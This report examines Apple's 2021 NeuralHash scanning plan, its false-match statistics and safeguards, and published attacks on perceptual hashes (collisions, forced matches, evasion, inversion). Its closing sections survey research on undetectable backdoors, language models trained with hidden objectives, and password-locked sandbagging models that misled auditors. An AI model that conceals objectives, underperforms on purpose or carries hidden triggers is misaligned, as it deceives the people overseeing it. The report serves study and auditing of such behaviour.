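A high threshold also lets some people with known abuse images go undetected. Someone with 20 would never reach it, and some people with 35 would not either, because NeuralHash misses some copies. Forsyth considered the system nearly certain to catch anyone who stored many known images. This is plausible, since someone with several hundred could escape detection only if NeuralHash missed the great majority of them.

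### The chance of thirty false matches

The one-in-a-trillion figure comes from a calculation, because no company could test enough accounts to measure it. Let p be the chance that a harmless photo produces a false match and N the number of photos in an account. If each photo is a separate draw with the same chance, the probability of at least 30 false matches is

Σ (from k = 30 to N) of C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

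where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k photos out of N. With Apple's assumed rate of one in a million, the formula gives these results:

| Photos in the account | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 3 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 × 10⁻³³ |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

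If the hash wrongly matches one photo in a million, nearly one in ten innocent accounts with 100,000 photos would have at least one false match, so a system that reported people after a single match would be useless. The chance of an innocent account reaching a threshold of 30 false matches stays below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos. This fits Apple's remark that it had assumed every library to be larger than the largest one in existence.

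These tiny numbers come from multiplying small chances together, which is valid only if a false match on one photo doesn't make a false match on another more likely. But people often take several pictures of the same thing, and a perceptual hash is designed to give such pictures the same code. The protocol, as Bhowmick and colleagues define it, counts two different photos with the same hash as two matches. Suppose an account contains a burst of 30 nearly identical shots that all have the same NeuralHash. Either all of them match falsely or none does, so the chance of 30 false matches from this burst alone is one in a million, which is a million times Apple's target.

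Real bursts would be slightly less uniform, because small movements change some of the bits. But even if only one account in a thousand contained such a set, the average risk across all accounts would be one in a billion, still a thousand times the published figure.

Error rates may also depend on what people photograph. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed two sets of 202,599 unaltered pictures, one of celebrities' faces and one without people. They found 12 cases in which clearly different faces shared a NeuralHash, and no false matches in the other set. Apple reproduced their results. The researchers compared the pictures with each other, not with NCMEC's list, so their counts cannot replace Apple's error rate. But the counts suggest that an error rate averaged over 100 million mixed photos may be too low for someone who mainly takes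 portraits. If such a person had 100,000 photos and an error rate 100 times Apple's assumption, they could expect ten false matches, and the chance of reaching 30 would be about one in four million, as in the last row of the table.

A wrongful report is still not likely. The second hash would probably reject many of these false matches, provided it errs on different pictures from the first, and a human reviewer would recognise a harmless picture such as a birthday cake. But the "one in a trillion" figure assumes that the pictures in a library are unrelated to each other. Apple's test could confirm the average error rate, but not that assumption.

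### What Apple could estimate below the threshold

Apple stated that its servers could not count an account's true matches before the account reached the threshold. In *Obfuscated Apples*, an analysis from 10 August 2021, Lewis argued that Apple could still estimate them because it set how often phones produced synthetic vouchers. Apple had not yet published its threshold, so Lewis assumed ten and worked backwards from the one-in-a-trillion claim to an error rate of one in 2,858 photos. On those figures, an apparent match would be real rather than synthetic 63 per cent of the time for a new parent who takes 50 photos a day, and 11 per cent of the time for someone who takes three or four.

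Apple's later figures undercut these percentages. At one error per million photos, the same parent would have a false match about once in 55 years, so nearly every apparent match would be synthetic. But the argument still works for an account with true matches. If a phone randomly produces about 30 synthetic vouchers a year, the yearly number will usually fall between 19 and 41. An account with 20 true matches would show about 50 in total and stand out. Educated Guesswork made a similar point and added that phones could hide more by varying the rate at random.

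The encryption protects the pictures below the threshold, but the number of matches has only statistical protection. An estimate of that number would interest an investigator even if nobody could open any vouchers. Such an estimate would be even more troubling if the list contained something other than abuse images.

### Safeguards for the list

The protocol works the same way whatever pictures are behind the hashes, so a list of protest posters or leaked documents would produce vouchers just as a list of abuse images does. Apple accepted in its security review that someone might add such pictures, by mistake or under pressure from a government, and that it could not inspect the originals to check. It proposed several safeguards.

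Apple would use only hashes supplied independently by at least two child safety organisations in countries with different governments. If one government forced its national organisation to add a picture, Apple's software would discard the hash because no other organisation had submitted it. An outside auditor or a participating organisation could check this step. Each organisation would confirm which database it had sent, and Apple would show, in a secure room on its premises, that the list on the phones contained only hashes that appeared in more than one database.

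The audit would show that Apple had added no hashes of its own. This was a real gain, because the cryptography does not stop Apple from adding them. Bhowmick and colleagues note that a dishonest company could fill the table's empty positions with extra hashes instead of random values. They say a third party who knew both the hashes and the table could certify the table, but they leave the problem to measures outside the protocol. But the auditor would not see the pictures, so could not tell whether the organisations had submitted only abuse images. The rule also offers little protection if two governments cooperate. Apple's papers name NCMEC but no second organisation.

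The list, NeuralHash and the threshold would all be part of the signed operating system, which Apple distributes in the same form to everyone. Apple said it therefore could not send a special list to one dissident or one country. Security researchers could test this by comparing the files on different phones and inspecting the code that used them. Most owners would have to rely on those researchers. Only parts of Apple's operating system are open source, so inspecting the rest means working backwards from the finished program. A shared list also protects only against singling people out, because if it includes a picture that doesn't belong there, everyone's photos are compared with that picture.

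Apple promised to publish a root hash, a single cryptographic code computed from the whole encrypted list, for each version of its operating systems, along with the match threshold. Changing any entry in the list would change the hash. Users could find their own phone's hash in Settings and compare it with the published one. This was the only check that an ordinary owner could carry out. If Settings displayed the true value, the comparison would show whether the phone had the official list, but not which pictures the list was made from.

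Apple argued that if a political picture did get onto the list, its human reviewers would see that the matching pictures were not child abuse and would not report them. A government would therefore have to corrupt two organisations and also get Apple to instruct its reviewers. Apple promised to refuse such requests. Outsiders could not check the reviewers' instructions, because the proposed audit covered only the list. By the time of the review, the pictures would also have reached Apple, where a court or an insider might obtain them.

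Even with all of these safeguards, the owner of a phone could not find out whether the list contained a particular photograph of a demonstration. Uploading the photograph as a test would not help, because the phone would give no sign of a match.

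## What hash collisions show

A hash collision occurs when two different images receive the same perceptual hash, or hashes close enough to count as a match. Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, outsiders could produce collisions for NeuralHash at will, and many critics took this as proof that the whole plan was unsafe. The collisions do not support all the conclusions people drew from them.

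### The extraction of NeuralHash

On 17 August 2021, someone using the apparent pseudonym Asuhariet Ygvar posted a working reconstruction of NeuralHash on GitHub, according to a press report quoted by OSnews. Apple had put the network on iPhones before it announced the plan. Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) traced it to iOS 14.3, and Gizmodo reported that Ygvar had found it there in obfuscated form. Within a couple of hours of the posting, another researcher, Cory Cornelius, had made two dissimilar images with the same hash.

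According to 9to5Mac, Apple told the news site Motherboard that this was not the final version and that it had never meant to keep the algorithm secret. Nobody could test the first claim, because Apple withdrew the plan before releasing a final version. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone running iOS 16.2 and still found collisions. They report that Apple's devices still contain the algorithm and that Apple has not disclosed what it is for.

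Early tests of the extracted model suggested that NeuralHash tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. Ygvar noticed that different devices can compute slightly different hashes for the same picture, because small rounding differences add up over more than 200 layers. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* treats this mismatch as a minor operational problem, which Apple could solve by making the results consistent or by putting every variant on the list.

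### Collisions between unaltered photos

Cornelius built the colliding pair on purpose. Accidental collisions matter more to most users, who would have no idea that one of their photos had matched. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), a post by the co-founder of a computer vision company, describes a search through the 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet, a public collection used to train and test image software. Apart from exact duplicates, the search found 595 matches. Nearly all were resized, cropped or watermarked copies, which the algorithm is meant to match. Only two pairs showed different things: a nail and a ski, and a hatchet and a nematode worm.

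The post reports two false matches in two trillion comparisons, but that counts every pair twice. With about one trillion distinct pairs, the rate is one in 512 billion. Whether this agrees with Apple's figures depends on the length of the secret list. At this rate, a list of about 15,000 hashes would produce the three false matches per 100 million photos that Apple measured, and a list of about 500,000 would produce the one in a million that Apple assumed for safety. Because the estimate is based on only two collisions, the true rate could be eight times lower or nearly four times higher. Still, this was an independent check on a company's claim, and Roboflow concluded that NeuralHash worked better than expected.

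Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 collisions among 202,599 pictures of celebrities' faces, or one in 1.7 billion pairs, which is about 300 times the ImageNet rate. The first collision among the faces appeared after about 2¹⁶ pictures (65,000), whereas it should take about 2⁴⁸ (281 trillion) if NeuralHash spread pictures evenly over all possible 96-bit codes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present their work as the first to show exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, although Roboflow had published two pairs in 2021.

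Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also examined Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which counts similar hashes as a match as well as identical ones. The European Commission stated in 2023 that PhotoDNA's rate of false matches was at most one in 50 billion. They traced this number to a 2019 report by PhotoDNA's co-creator Hany Farid, which does not explain how he arrived at it. In their own search, the first pairs of unlike pictures with nearly equal hashes appeared after 25,000 to 131,000 pictures, depending on how close the hashes had to be. That is one near-match in 300 million to 9 billion pairs. This rate looks much worse than the official figure, but the two can't be strictly compared without knowing whether the Commission's number refers to pictures or to pairs, and how close a match it assumes.

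### Three properties of a perceptual hash

*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) lists robustness, distinctness and non-reversibility as key properties of a perceptual hash. A robust hash stays nearly the same after small edits to a picture. A distinct hash differs between pictures that show different things. A non-reversible hash can't be used to recover the picture.

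Researchers usually measure how near two hashes are by the normalised Hamming distance, the share of bits in which they differ. For two pictures x and y with hashes of k bits, it is

δ(x, y) = (1/k) · Σ |hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)|

where hᵢ is the i-th bit of the hash. Two NeuralHash codes that differ in 24 of their 96 bits are at a distance of 0.25. A system that tolerates small differences sets a limit on this distance, below which two pictures count as a match.

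Each property can fail without the others. In a forced match, an attacker alters an innocent picture until it matches one on the list, which defeats distinctness. In an evasion, the attacker alters a listed picture until it no longer matches, which defeats robustness. Inversion recovers information about a picture from its hash. Educated Guesswork points out that forced matches and evasion exploit opposite qualities. Changing one pixel evades a cryptographic hash, but forging a match is practically impossible. A perceptual hash resists small edits, which makes a match easier to forge.

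The results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows how the hash function works internally, whereas a black-box attacker can only submit pictures and read the resulting hashes. Black-box attacks are hard to prevent when the scanner is on a phone, because the function runs on hardware the attacker owns.

### Forced matches

Struppek and colleagues described the inner structure of NeuralHash and used it to alter pictures so that their hashes matched those of quite different pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe the changes as imperceptible. The result was not very surprising, because NeuralHash is a fairly standard neural network and researchers already knew how to mislead such networks with small changes to an image.

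*Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) attacked PhotoDNA and PDQ, two functions that companies already use on their servers. Both are harder targets than NeuralHash because the standard white-box methods don't work on them. Facebook published PDQ in 2019, but Microsoft keeps PhotoDNA confidential, so the researchers used what appears to be a genuine leaked copy. They drew 30 random pairs of ImageNet pictures and tried to alter the first picture in each pair so that its hash matched the second's. They needed only the second picture's hash, so an attacker who obtained a list of hashes would not need to possess any illegal images.

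*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) judged perceptual hashing much more favourably after testing black-box attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the success rates from both studies, using the best result where the researchers tried several attacks.

| Hash function | Forced matches, Prokos and colleagues | Forced matches, Madden and colleagues | Evasion, Madden and colleagues |
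|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 17 of 30 in the main run, 90% in the best variant | 0% | 92% |
| PDQ | 30 of 30 | 0% | 1% |
| NeuralHash | not tested | 0% | 28% |

The studies disagree mainly because they defined success differently. Companies do not publish their distance limits for PhotoDNA, so Prokos and colleagues chose limits at which 157 unlike test pictures did not match each other. For PDQ, this allowed 90 of the 256 bits to differ. Madden and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if less than a tenth of the bits differed and the picture had not changed too much. They also gave each attack a few thousand tries, whereas they say the earlier study used hundreds of thousands or more.

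Madden and colleagues are right that a match under a loose limit proves little. But Prokos and colleagues also obtained exact PDQ matches for every pair when they let the attack run longer, although the pictures became very noisy. With PhotoDNA, they got one picture far below their own limit with only slight damage. A cap on tries is more realistic for a scanner on a server, where a company can block a customer who keeps uploading variants of one picture, than for one on a phone, which its owner can leave running all night. Madden and colleagues mention that slow software restricted how many tries they could make. Their results therefore suggest that these functions withstand an attacker who has a limited number of tries and no access to their inner workings, though Ygvar had already given everyone that access to NeuralHash.

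### Evasion

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested evasion on PDQ and four simpler hash functions, but not on NeuralHash or PhotoDNA. They compiled lists of 100,000 ImageNet pictures and, over ten rounds, altered 10,000 listed pictures for each function. Across the five functions, only one altered picture was detected. The altered pictures still showed the same content, and most of the changes were hard to see.

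A service could loosen its distance limit so that altered copies match again, but more innocent pictures would then match too. Jain and colleagues estimated the effect on WhatsApp, whose users shared 4.5 billion pictures a day in 2017. PDQ would wrongly flag about one million pictures a day at the strictest limit they tried, and 1.6 billion, more than a third of the total, at the loosest, which allowed 90 bits to differ. Prokos and colleagues used the same 90-bit limit for their PDQ matches, so their perfect score in the table applies to a setting that no large service could use.

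Adding the altered copies to the list would not help much either. When Jain and colleagues made 50 versions of the same picture, the hashes were about as far from each other as from the original, so a service could not predict the hash of the next version. Each addition also makes false matches more frequent. At the collision rate that Roboflow found for NeuralHash, a list of 47.2 million entries, the figure Jain and colleagues cite for NCMEC's database, would wrongly match about one photo in 11,000. Apple's own test had a far lower error rate, probably because it used a much shorter list or photos less prone to collisions.

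Jain and colleagues also doubted that requiring several matches, as Apple planned, would solve the problem. They compared an offender who has 100 listed pictures among 1,000 with an innocent person who has 1,000 harmless ones. In their model, the two are about equally likely to reach any given number of matches. This assumes that the offender has altered all 100 listed pictures so that they match no more often than harmless ones. The argument therefore holds for a careful offender, but a threshold would still catch someone who stores many unaltered copies, the case Apple had in mind.

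Madden and colleagues describe all three functions as notably robust, which overstates the robustness of PhotoDNA, since 92 per cent of altered pictures escaped it. Their low figure for PDQ again reflects the small number of tries, since Jain and colleagues allowed up to eight million per picture. Their figure of 28 per cent for NeuralHash understates how easily Apple's system could be evaded. They counted an evasion only when at least 30 per cent of the bits changed, or 29 of NeuralHash's 96, whereas one changed bit was enough in Apple's design.

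Their proposed defence has the same difficulty. The service would randomly flip a tenth of the bits in each hash to make an attacker's feedback less reliable. This cut the success rate against PhotoDNA from 92 to 27 per cent. Apple could not have used this method, because a hash with flipped bits would no longer exactly match the one on the list. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash also has a high rate of missing copies that nobody has tried to disguise.

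### Recovering a picture from its hash

Microsoft initially claimed that nobody could reconstruct a picture from its PhotoDNA hash. Madden and colleagues tested this by training neural networks to turn hashes back into pictures from three collections: handwritten digits, celebrity faces, and photos of animals and vehicles. The networks failed with the animals and vehicles. They had some success with the digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA hashes, and the reconstructed faces were not good enough to identify anyone.

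PhotoDNA's hash has 1,152 bits, 12 times as many as NeuralHash's, so it can hold more information about a picture. Digits and faces are also easier to reconstruct than other subjects, because most pictures of a face, or of a given digit, have a similar layout. A network trained on thousands of portraits can produce a plausible face from very little information, though it may not be the right face.

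A hash can still reveal something about a picture even when the picture can't be reconstructed from it. Struppek and colleagues used NeuralHash codes to guess what kind of thing a picture showed, and were right up to 52 per cent of the time in some categories, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. How much this matters depends on who can see the hashes. Prokos and colleagues describe a design called edge hashing, in which the phone sends the hash of every picture to a server, so the operator could learn something about pictures that match nothing. Apple could not have done this, because its design kept the hashes of unmatched photos encrypted. Apple also blinded the list of hashes to match against, so that phones could not read it. If a design put readable hashes on every phone, even a partial reconstruction might expose an abuse victim.

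### Apple's safeguards against false matches

Apple responded to the collisions by saying that a NeuralHash match alone would not lead to a report, because of the threshold, the second hash and the human review. Educated Guesswork adds the blinded list as a fourth obstacle.

These safeguards make it hard to frame someone. An attacker would first need the hashes of listed images, which in practice means possessing the images or getting the hashes from someone who does. Educated Guesswork expects some hashes to leak this way. The attacker would then have to make about 30 innocent-looking pictures with those hashes and persuade the victim to keep them in iCloud Photos. The pictures would also have to fool the second hash, which the attacker could not examine, and then the reviewer. If a picture looks harmless enough for the victim to keep, the reviewer will probably see that it is harmless too.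 Legal pornography is an exception, since a reviewer who sees only a small copy might mistake it for abuse.

Educated Guesswork suggested that Apple could show that the second hash made different mistakes from NeuralHash, without revealing the second function, by publishing figures on how often both wrongly match the same pictures. Someone who circulated large numbers of colliding pictures could also overwhelm the reviewers. But a false report to the police remains unlikely under this design. A service that reported after one match and skipped the review would be much easier to abuse. A false accusation can harm a user even if the police dismiss it, because, as Prokos and colleagues note, companies often ban reported users anyway.

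The objection to human review itself is more serious, because a reviewer prevents a false report by looking at a private picture that end-to-end encryption exists to hide from the company. Prokos and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to know who is sharing a certain political image and who can see a service's match notifications, perhaps as an employee or after a break-in. The attacker alters the image so that it matches a hash on the list and then circulates it. Everyone who forwards it through the service triggers a notification, so the attacker knows who sent it and when by the time a reviewer dismisses the matches. The danger from insiders is plausible, since US prosecutors charged Twitter employees in 2019 with spying on critics of the Saudi government.

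Apple's threshold would have made this much harder, since one altered image would produce only one match per account. In 2021, Apple could also already read iCloud photos on its servers. The objection is therefore fairly weak against Apple's plan, but strong against an encrypted messaging app that sends a picture for review after a single match.

Apple had no real answer to evasion. Hiding NeuralHash would have conflicted with its promise that researchers could check the system, and the network was already public. Educated Guesswork did not consider the possibility of evasion a fatal flaw, because anyone who wanted to avoid Apple's scan could turn off iCloud Photos. That argument works only for a voluntary system. If a law required scanning in every messaging app, offenders would have a reason to alter their pictures, while everyone else's pictures would still be scanned.

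### Collisions and misuse by the vendor

A vendor that controls the list can make a harmless picture match by adding the picture's hash, while an outsider needs a collision. Roboflow, which had just published two natural collisions, thought the database was perhaps the most worrying part of Apple's plan because nobody could inspect the original images. Abelson and colleagues ask what would prevent someone from adding lawful material that displeases a government.

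A better hash function would not prevent a vendor or government from misusing the scanner. If NeuralHash never produced a false match, it would protect people whose photos resembled nothing on the list. But if the list included a banned leaflet, the improved function would also more reliably identify people who had copies. The collision studies measure how often a scanner finds something other than its target, but the danger from a vendor or government lies mainly in the choice of target.

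A dishonest supplier could still use collisions to deceive someone who inspects the list, by disguising a political target as an abuse image. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* that a supplier could even hide face recognition in the hash function itself.

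## Detectors with an undisclosed second purpose

A detector has an undisclosed second purpose if it performs a function beyond the one its supplier declares. It may still do the declared job well. For example, a scanner that finds copies of listed abuse images might also report photos of a particular journalist. The extra function can be in the model that turns pictures into hashes or scores, or in the list of targets. Researchers have built and measured an example of each in the laboratory. None of the studies described here reports such a function in a scanner that a vendor has released.

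### A hash function that recognises chosen people

In their 2023 experiment on hidden face recognition, Jain and colleagues imagined a supplier who wants to find photos of one person. The supplier provides the hash function for a scanning system, perhaps under a government mandate, can add entries to the hash list, and sees the pictures that match. The researchers picked ten people at random from a collection of 2.4 million photos of 8,514 people. For each person, they trained one network both to match copies of images and to recognise that person. They also trained ten ordinary networks only to match copies.

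They then tested the networks on new photos of the ten people. The median network with the hidden purpose flagged 67.2 per cent of its target's photos, compared with 1.2 per cent for the ordinary networks. A customer who tested only the declared function, copy detection, would see no difference between the two kinds of network. On a standard measure that runs from 0 to 100, they scored 59.2 and 59.4. Both found about half of the altered copies, and about 90 per cent of their matches were right.

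The networks with a hidden purpose flagged only 0.5 per cent of photos of people other than their target, so an auditor who tried one out on colleagues' faces would see almost no matches. The total number of false matches would not raise suspicion either, because in a simulation of the complete system these networks produced 2,774 per million pictures and the ordinary ones produced 2,873.

A single network trained to recognise all ten people still flagged 51.3 per cent of their photos. The rate fell to 34.7 per cent when the researchers trained with 25 photos instead of 100, so the supplier needs a fair number of pictures of each target. A stricter match threshold offered little protection, since it left the recognition rate at 65.5 per cent, and it cut the share of altered copies that the scanner found from 49 to 32 per cent.

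The function also needs an entry for the target in the hash list. One entry per person was often enough, and it could come from a picture that looked illegal to anyone checking the list. Apple's rule that two organisations must supply each hash would have made this harder, because the supplier would have to get the same picture into two databases.

The function would be less useful for tracking someone than one might expect from the 67 per cent figure. In the test, about half of the pictures that matched the target's entry showed someone else, and a real service carries far more pictures of other people. The networks made 82.7 of these false matches per million photos. On a service with 4.5 billion pictures a day, WhatsApp's volume in 2017, that would mean up to 370,000 false matches a day for one target. The scanner would reduce billions of pictures to a few hundred thousand, which would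 help a state that can search them with ordinary face recognition, but it could not reliably locate anyone on its own.

### Surveillance of places through the hash list

In *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022) kept the hash function and altered the list to find out whether an attacker could watch a place through visitors' photos. If phones scan those photos and some match the list, whoever reviews the matches can see the place and the people in it.

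The researchers used animal pictures as a stand-in for illegal images. They took a list of 100,000 hashes and aimed 5,000 of them (5 per cent) at one place at a time. The pictures behind these hashes still looked like animals, so a person checking them would not have seen the place. Photos of four tourist sites came from Instagram, and the researchers filmed two rooms themselves. The table shows the share of visitors' photos that the scanner flagged.

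| Place | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 40% | 18% |
| Lennon Wall | 28% | 38% |
| Stonehenge | 37% | 41% |
| Pyramids of Giza | 23% | 31% |
| Room 1 | 57% | 29% |
| Room 2 | 85% | 59% |

Hooda and colleagues summarise this as a surveillance rate above 40 per cent. The average is 45 per cent for NeuralHash but 36 per cent for PDQ, and only four of the twelve results exceed 40 per cent. NeuralHash's best results were for the rooms, because the researchers could film them thoroughly beforehand.

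The rate dropped when visitors' photos differed from those the attacker had collected. It fell from 57 to 36 per cent in different lighting and to 32 per cent after someone had moved the furniture. People in the foreground also lowered the rate. When a person filled a quarter of the picture, the rate for NeuralHash fell from 65 to 22 per cent, and when a person filled more than 35 per cent, the scanner flagged nothing. The method would therefore collect views of a room with people in it more often than close portraits.

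The altered share of the list can be smaller than 5 per cent, because whether a photo of the room matches depends on how many entries the attacker has aimed at the room, not on the length of the rest of the list. In a list as long as NCMEC's, which has 47.2 million hashes, 5,000 entries would be about one in 9,400. An auditor who inspected a random sample of 1,000 pictures would probably see none of the 5,000.

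Hooda and colleagues also found that a more robust scanner is easier to misuse. A looser distance limit catches more edited copies, but it also lets more views of the same room match. In the main tests, two NeuralHash codes could differ in up to 10 per cent of their bits and still match, and the scanner found about 40 per cent of moderately edited target images. To prevent the surveillance, the limit would have had to drop to about 2 per cent of the bits, at which the scanner found only 2 per cent of those images. For PDQ, preventing the surveillance would have halved detection, from about 30 to 15 per cent.

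We can learn little from these results about Apple's 2021 plan, which required identical hashes and so was stricter than even the limit the researchers considered safe. The main tests also accepted false matches on 1 per cent of harmless pictures. On a service with 4.5 billion pictures a day, that would be 45 million false matches a day, too many to review. The experiment is more of a warning that a government wanting to catch more edited images might later ask for looser matching, which would also make the scanner better at watching places.

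### Testing from outside

Someone who suspects a hidden function can feed the detector a large number of inputs and look for unexpected matches. Suppose each random input has a chance p of triggering the function. The probability that n independent inputs all fail to trigger it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest hit rate still compatible with finding nothing, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the p for which this probability equals 0.05:

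(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After a million tests without a hit, the tester can be fairly confident that the function responds to fewer than three inputs in a million. This would rule out a function that flags every face or every mention of a political party. But on a service that carries 4.5 billion pictures a day, three in a million is still 13,500 pictures a day.

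A function that looks for one person can be triggered much less often than that. Suppose the person appears in one of every billion pictures and the function recognises 67 per cent of them. A test with a million random pictures would have a 99.9 per cent chance of not triggering the function, and the tester would need about 4.5 billion pictures for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit. A function that looks for a phrase is even harder to find this way. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years.

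The bound also holds only for the kind of input the tester used. Testing a detector on a million holiday photos does not show how it treats screenshots of messages.

An auditor who has photos of the target, however, needs only a few tests to detect the hidden function. At a recognition rate of 67 per cent, three unrelated photos of the target give a 96 per cent chance of at least one hit. For this reason, Jain and colleagues do not claim that their function is undetectable. Auditors could easily test three photos each of 10,000 politicians, journalists and activists, but they would miss a target who was not a public figure.

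They would also have to see the results, which Apple's design hid from the phone's owner. Researchers who had extracted the hash function could instead check whether different photos of the same person received unusually similar hashes.

### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some cases no test can find a hidden function in a model, however cleverly the tester chooses the inputs. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides on loans. The model performs well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. Computer scientists call a hidden function of this kind a backdoor.

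A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key. For every efficient test T that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, the difference

|Pr[T(altered model) = 1] − Pr[T(honest model) = 1]|

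must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any power of the key's length. The test is then practically no better than a coin toss.

Their first result applies to any classifier, provided that the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but almost all modern cryptography depends on it, including digital signatures. Without the key, nobody can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, just as nobody can forge a signature. Retraining the model a little does not necessarily remove the backdoor.

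The theorem does not make auditing a scanner from outside hopeless, because it covers only triggers that nobody but the key holder can produce. Anyone with a photo of a journalist can test a scanner for that journalist's face, so the theorem does not apply to the face recognition that Jain and colleagues hid in a hash function. It applies to a supplier who circulates a specially marked document to find out who has a copy, or who wants to let certain people's files past the scanner.

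### When the weights are public

Vendors can give auditors more to examine by publishing a model's weights, as Meta has offered to do for Scam Alert. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second result that holds even if the tester sees all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two types of network, each with a single hidden layer built from random numbers. For one type, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers rely on the same kind of problem. For the other type, the proof assumes that a faint pattern in noisy data is hard to find. Neither type resembles a deep network such as NeuralHash.

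*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to many-layered networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must compress the input using fixed random numbers. The remaining layers must not magnify or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a photo. If the first layer compresses strongly enough, even a tester with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing whether the network has a backdoor.

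In the design by Bogdanov and colleagues, whoever holds the secret can take any input and find a distant one that the network treats as almost the same. In a perceptual hash function, that person could produce collisions on demand, which would be infeasible for anyone else. They also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 work's two designs for published weights, where someone without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the person who has it.

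An ordinary image network learns its first layer from data, so it does not meet the first of the three conditions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) studies more typical networks and gives experiments and a proof for an idealised case, but it does not fully prove undetectability when the weights are public. A full proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has yet found. The theorems therefore leave open whether hidden functions in a phone's published model can be found, but they do show that publishing weights does not, in general, guarantee finding such functions.

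Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied hidden functions that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. Kaneko proved that if training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those labels, an auditor with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it too. Training therefore cannot install a trigger this way if its rule is too hard for the auditor to learn.

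Experiments on four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, were consistent with this. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the models applied it correctly to 86 to 94 per cent of new inputs, and the auditor's reconstruction was right on 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem, both accuracies stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

The proof limits what an outside firm could hide if it only labelled training data for a vendor. It does not cover the vendor itself, which can set the weights directly. Kaneko also assumes that the auditor already has examples that trigger the function, but random testing fails to find such examples.

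### Audits of language models for hidden objectives

Auditors can get more evidence from a detector that is a language model, such as the version of Gemma in Singapore's scam detector, because they can question it and read its answers. Several research teams have planted hidden behaviours in language models and measured how often auditors found them. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams identified the model's hidden objective.

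*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on a larger scale, with 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and further training had made it unlikely to disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. The researchers used a generous standard, counting a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

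With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Adding the best tool, which used a second model to write many openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent. Tools that examined the model's internal activity, which require access to the weights, did worse than the best prompt-only tools.

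One of the 14 behaviours resembles a detector that singles out certain people. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's messages instead of its own, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. Training had left traces of the trigger in the model's text, but a hash function would not offer such clues because it outputs only a short code.

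The models in AuditBench included no decoys. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by letting one team try to mislead another. The first team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had 160 working hours and could inspect the models' internal workings, but could not retrain them. They classified only one of the five correctly, accusing all three harmless models and missing one of the other two. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

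Five models are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the contest is closer to the situation with a dishonest vendor, who would also try to mislead auditors. Taylor and colleagues were more successful at removing the hidden behaviour than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore both models' full performance on that test. This helps a developer who is worried about its own model, but a phone's owner usually cannot retrain the model that comes with the operating system.

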